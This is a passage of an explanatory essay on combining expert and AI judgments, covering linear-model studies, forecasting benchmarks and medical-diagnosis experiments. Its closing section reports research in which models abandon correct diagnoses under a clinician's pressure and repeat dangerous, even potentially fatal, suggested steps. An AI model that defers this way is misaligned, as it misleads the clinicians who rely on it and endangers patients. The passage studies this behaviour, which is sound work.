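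Private knowledge of this kind is the best reason to expect a person to improve on the model's judgment, because it makes her more accurate and her errors less like the model's. *The hybrid confirmation tree* cites an argument by Choudhary and co-authors that combining people and models works best when a decision needs both digital data and knowledge that people gain only from experience. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists were more accurate when they had the patient's history, which the AI never saw.

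If an expert knows a fact that the model lacks and can put it into words, she should be able to give it to the model before their judgments are combined. A physician can type that a patient stopped taking his tablets last week, but she may find it harder to describe why he looks ill to her. It is reasonable to let her overrule the formula that combines the judgments in such cases, but if she does so whenever she feels sure, she is again combining them in her head. An employer could ask her to write down her reason for each override and later check how often she was right.

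Rules can also combine answers only if the answers are comparable. Zöller and colleagues could merge free text only because medicine has a dictionary with more than 360,000 coded concepts. Nobody can average "operate now" and "wait six months", and a business strategy made of the most popular parts of two others may not be coherent. Whole lists of actions can be pooled, as in the NOHARM trial's hypothetical combined plans, but the pooled list keeps the bad suggestions as well as the good ones.

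The best weights depend on how accurate each judge is and how their errors correlate, but few organisations in uncertain domains have enough outcome data to estimate these. Equal weights are a reasonable fallback when the human and the model are similarly accurate. Zöller and colleagues found that equally weighted merged lists of diagnoses generally still beat individual physicians and individual models, although learned weights mostly did better.

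All of these rules also assume that the person reached her answer alone. The physicians and forecasters in the old data mostly did, but a physician today may well have asked a chatbot about the case before giving her opinion. If she has, a rule that combines her answer with the model's would count much of the same opinion twice.

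## What do the results show about the model's own judgment?

How much weight to give a model's judgment on a new case depends on why it scored well on earlier ones. GPT-5 beat unaided kidney specialists by 40 points. A lead like that has at least four possible explanations, which imply different predictions.

| Explanation | What it means | What we should see if it's right |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | The model has read this case, or a very similar one, along with the answer | Scores fall on cases published after its training data ended |
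| Consensus | It gives the answer most experts would give, without any one expert's lapses | It beats most individual experts but not a good panel, and it is wrong where the whole profession is wrong |
| Reasoning | It works out what the facts of a new case imply | It does well on new cases, even where most experts are wrong |
| Style | The marking rewards answers that read like a good expert's | Its lead shrinks when someone checks the answer against a fact |

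All four explanations could be partly true, in different proportions for different tasks. The proportions matter to a buyer such as a hospital. If consensus explains most of the score, the hospital is getting something like a cheap panel of experts, which would be useful but unlikely to catch mistakes that the whole field makes.

### How an imitation can beat the original

A system trained to imitate people's writing could judge better than those people do. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, showed how this can happen with a much simpler imitation. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had used 11 scores from a personality test to rate how likely each of 861 patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula that predicted the ratings from the scores, without using the patients' real diagnoses. The formula only gave each score the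 weight that the psychologist seemed to give it.

| Who or what made the rating | Correlation with the real diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Formula imitating the typical psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Formula imitating that average | 0.33 |
| Formula based on real diagnoses | 0.44 |

The formula imitating each psychologist was more accurate than the psychologist in 86% of cases. When Goldberg built each formula using only a seventh of the patients and tested it on the rest, it was still more accurate 79% of the time.

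His equation for a psychologist's accuracy explains why. In simplified form, it is

psychologist's accuracy = formula's accuracy × consistency + insight

A psychologist's consistency is how closely her ratings follow her own formula, and her insight is the accuracy she gains by departing from it. For the typical psychologist, the formula's accuracy times her consistency, plus her insight, is about 0.31 × 0.77 + 0.05 = 0.29, close to the 0.28 in the table. Inconsistency lowered her accuracy by about 0.07, and insight added back only 0.05.

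Averaging 29 people already removes most of their inconsistency, so imitating the average didn't improve accuracy further. Imitating it also didn't remove the errors they shared. Goldberg quotes Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser's warning that if judges share a misconception about a piece of evidence, a formula that imitates them will reproduce the error. The formula based on real diagnoses was much more accurate than the whole panel.

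In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes doubted that the imitations had captured much wisdom. He and a colleague had built 10,000 formulas with random weights, fixing only whether each score raised or lowered the rating. On Goldberg's patients, these averaged 0.30, about the same as the formulas that imitated psychologists. Equal weights did better than the psychologists' weights in all five studies Dawes compared.

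He concluded that experts know what to look for but are bad at combining what they find. In one of his examples, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall ratings of severity were almost useless for predicting how long the patients would live, but the features they had noted in the biopsies did predict survival once a regression combined them. Similarly, in a vignette study, a physician has already picked out the facts that the model combines.

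A language model is far more complicated than a weighted sum, but *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar effect in a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. The researchers trained it to predict the next move in online chess games by players below a certain rating. Versions trained on games by players rated up to 1000 or 1300 played at about 1500.

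This worked only when the network nearly always chose the move to which it gave the highest probability. Suppose that 40% of players find the best move in a position and the rest split evenly among six bad moves. A network that copies these proportions finds the best move 40% of the time, while one that always picks the most common move finds it every time. But if 60% of players make the same mistake, the second network makes it every time. A version trained on players rated up to 1500 played no better than they did, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to less variety in the training games.

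### What each yardstick can rule out

Panel-scored tasks can't separate these explanations, because a panel may reward consensus or a thorough style as readily as good reasoning. The kidney cases had known diagnoses, so style can't account for much of GPT-5's lead on them. But physicians eventually solved those cases, so the profession already knew how to recognise the diseases, and consensus could still explain the lead.

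Recall of published cases probably isn't the main explanation either. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The models were not consistently better on cases published before their training data ended than on later ones. With so few cases, the comparison could miss a modest advantage, but a model that relied mainly on remembered answers should have done much worse on the later cases.

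Questions about the future rule out more alternative explanations for a model's success. Models can't have memorized the answers to ForecastBench's questions, as Epoch AI points out, and the benchmark gives no credit for style. Recall and style therefore can't explain why the best systems roughly match superforecasters on ForecastBench and professionals on Metaculus, or why the best model in the Kickstarter tournament outranked the best investor. A model may still draw on similar past events, but human forecasters also do that when they start from base rates.

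It is harder to tell whether a model is reasoning or only imitating consensus. A model that only imitates consensus should beat most individuals but not a well-informed group. Dominus found roughly this pattern on ForecastBench, where no system demonstrably beat the market price. This isn't strong evidence against reasoning, because a busy market is hard to beat even for someone who reasons well.

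Two results are evidence that consensus doesn't fully explain the models' accuracy. In the Kickstarter tournament, the average model did much better than the merged ranking of 346 managers, which was barely better than chance. The models therefore weren't just reproducing what those managers collectively believed, although they may have absorbed the views of people who knew more about crowdfunding. In *AIA Forecaster*, a blend of a model's forecasts and market prices beat the market, so the model must have contributed something that the prices lacked.

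Astral Codex Ten reports a claim of much larger gains. The founder of a forecasting start-up said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. It would be hard to make that much by repeating the consensus, but founders whose systems lost money have less reason to publicize their results.

Mathematics offers better evidence that models can reason. De Neufville changed his mind about AI forecasters partly because language models can now solve important open problems in mathematics. Nobody has written down the answer to an open problem, so a model can't solve one by repeating experts. But mathematicians can check a proof step by step, which isn't possible with a five-year political forecast. Success in mathematics makes it more plausible that models can also reason well about politics or business, but doesn't establish it.

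Current forecasting systems also do much more than imitate, so their success doesn't show how far imitation alone can go. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which software searches for evidence, gives it to a model in a structured prompt and combines several forecasts. Developers also train models by reinforcement, rewarding good answers. If the reward depends on what happened, this training resembles Goldberg's formula based on real diagnoses more than his imitations of psychologists, but if it depends on which answers people like, it could teach style instead.

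### Do models inherit people's mistakes?

If models mostly reproduce consensus, they should make the same mistakes as people, and as each other. Spiro looked for both patterns in 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus that resolved between 2019 and 2025. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a probability for every question, without internet search. Spiro defined the error as the probability minus the outcome, so a positive error means the model rated the event too likely.

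The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82, and Gemini's errors had correlations of about 0.75 and 0.74 with theirs, so the average across the three pairs was 0.77. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Some outcomes might have been in the models' training data, so Spiro also removed the 154 questions that all three had answered correctly with near certainty. The average correlation on the other 414 was 0.78.

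If errors correlate at 0.77, averaging three equally good models is about as useful as averaging 1.2 independent ones (3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77)). But part of that correlation comes from chance in the outcomes rather than shared bias. Suppose two perfect forecasters both give an event its true chance of 30%. If it happens, both are 70 points too low, and if it doesn't, both are 30 points too high, so their errors match exactly. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters but doesn't calculate them for these questions, so the gap between models and humans may be smaller than it looks.

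To compare models with people, Spiro averaged the errors by topic.

| Topic | Models' average error | Metaculus crowd before ChatGPT | Metaculus crowd afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | +0.08 | 0.00 | +0.02 |
| Geopolitics | +0.07 | +0.07 | −0.07 |
| Health | +0.12 | −0.02 | +0.17 |
| Society | +0.17 | +0.13 | +0.03 |
| Technology | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.08 |

Across the five topics, the models' errors correlated at 0.87 with the errors the crowd made before ChatGPT. Those forecasters couldn't have got their errors from ChatGPT, so Spiro suggests the models learned human biases from human writing. A forecaster who is too excited about new technology might then consult a model and get an answer with the same bias.

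The evidence for this is weak. A correlation across five topics can easily arise by chance (p = 0.053), and this one drops to about 0.55 without technology, which had only 16 questions from before ChatGPT. Shared luck could also produce the pattern. If several promising technologies failed for reasons nobody could have foreseen, people and models would both look too optimistic about technology. The correlation with the crowd's later errors was −0.28, but the change was well within what chance would produce.

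Newer models have also replaced all three of these. They weren't even good imitations of the crowd's consensus, since the best of them had a Brier score of 0.161 and the Metaculus crowd scored 0.084. (The crowd could follow the news, and the models couldn't.)

Shared errors may still be a problem in newer models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites two 2025 studies in which different models' errors were correlated, with stronger correlations among more capable models. Aitchison and colleagues found that GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave very similar forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions. Grok 4 and a model trained with reinforcement learning on other forecasting questions differed more from those three.

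The researchers then looked for the most accurate combination of five forecasts. It contained two from the reinforcement-trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. Removing Grok, which ranked only third by itself, lowered the combined score by about 1.7 points on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, because other models gave nearly the same forecasts. The researchers report no margins of error for these figures. Models can also agree because they are all close to the truth, so similar forecasts are only indirect evidence of shared bias.

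More capable models don't copy every human bias, either. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave older models from four companies classic psychology questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave rational answers to all ten questions about beliefs, such as how to update on evidence, while its predecessor, Gemini 1.0 Pro, did so on only two. But on questions about preferences, such as whether to take a sure $500 or a 50% chance of $1,000, the more capable models tended to answer more like people. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of those six questions, and its predecessor, Claude 2, to one.

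Recall could explain the good results on beliefs, because textbooks discuss many of these questions. But the larger models also did well at predicting the next values in random series of numbers, and no textbook would have contained those answers. On the same task, smaller models, like people, overestimated how long recent highs and lows would last.

### When the expert steers the model

So far, the model has been working alone. An expert who consults one often tells it what she thinks, and Lopez and colleagues measured how this changes its answer. They tested eight models with different amounts of reasoning, 21 versions in all, and ran every version 20 times on each of the 61 cases under three conditions:

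- *Alone*: the model saw only the case.
- *Expert input*: it also saw a clinician's list of possible diagnoses, which included the right one, and sensible next steps.
- *Flawed input*: the researchers removed the right diagnosis from the list and replaced the next steps with ones that an inexperienced clinician might suggest, some of them dangerous.

Although the model was instructed to do its own analysis and not to mimic the clinician, expert input raised the share of answers that included the right diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Some of that gain must come from copying, since the right diagnosis was on the clinician's list. Flawed input lowered the share by an average of 5.4 points, but the effect varied widely.

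| Model | Change after flawed input (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −29.8 |
| Llama 3.3 | −17.2 |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | −10.4 |
| GPT-5 with more reasoning | −1.7 to −4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.6 to −4.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.7 to +0.2 |

Models also repeated dangerous suggestions. Of the flawed next steps that clinicians thought could cause a patient's death, the average model repeated 32% in at least one of its 20 runs, and GPT-4o repeated 78%. A clinician having a single conversation would see fewer of them, because the average model repeated only 5% of these steps in more than half of its runs.

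The researchers then had each model choose a final diagnosis. The clinician argued for the right diagnosis if the model was wrong, and for a plausible wrong one if it was right.

| Model | Gave up a wrong diagnosis for the right one | Gave up the right diagnosis for a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |

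Models, like the experts who consult them, have difficulty deciding when to accept another opinion. GPT-4o accepted the other opinion almost every time, so a clinician could learn nothing from its agreement. Reasoning made GPT-5 much harder to mislead but also much harder to correct. It may not have become worse at telling good arguments from bad, since the cases it still got wrong may have been harder.

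Steering can make a model's advice less useful even when it makes the advice more accurate on average. In an invented example, a physician is right on 60 of 100 cases. Without seeing her answers, the model would be right on 80% of the cases she got right and 80% of those she got wrong. If she gives the model her answer first, its accuracy rises to 95% on the cases she got right but falls to 65% on those she got wrong.

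| Cases | Model right alone | Model right after seeing her answer |
|---|---|---|
| 60 she got right | 48 | 57 |
| 40 she got wrong | 32 | 26 |
| Total | 80 | 83 |

The model is now right on three more cases, but its extra right answers are all on cases she already gets right, and it can correct only 26 of her mistakes instead of 32.

People using a model may therefore do worse than the model alone because they get worse advice than it would have given alone, or because they don't make full use of the advice they get. Only the second explanation is possible in the kidney trial, because GPT-5 had produced its suggestions before the physicians answered. The same is true for the physicians in the dermatology study, which recorded the answers they saw. In the early GPT-4 trials and the NOHARM trial, physicians typed into a chat window, so how they steered the model could account for part of the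 gap, but nobody has measured how much.

Lopez and colleagues gave GPT-4o the answers that physicians had written in Everett and colleagues' trial, and its diagnoses moved toward the physicians'. GPT-4o shared at least three diagnoses with the physician in 8% of runs when it worked alone and in 79% after it saw the physician's answers.

This is much better evidence for keeping the expert's opinion out of the first prompt than the 58 matched cases in the original trial. When that isn't practical, the physician can tell the model that she is unsure. Adding such a statement restored the accuracy that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash had lost to flawed input, and the models still benefited from expert input. This approach was less reliable against the most dangerous suggestions. GPT-5 repeated 41% of the potentially fatal suggestions at least once without a warning, and between 37% and 52% with the various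 warnings the researchers tried.
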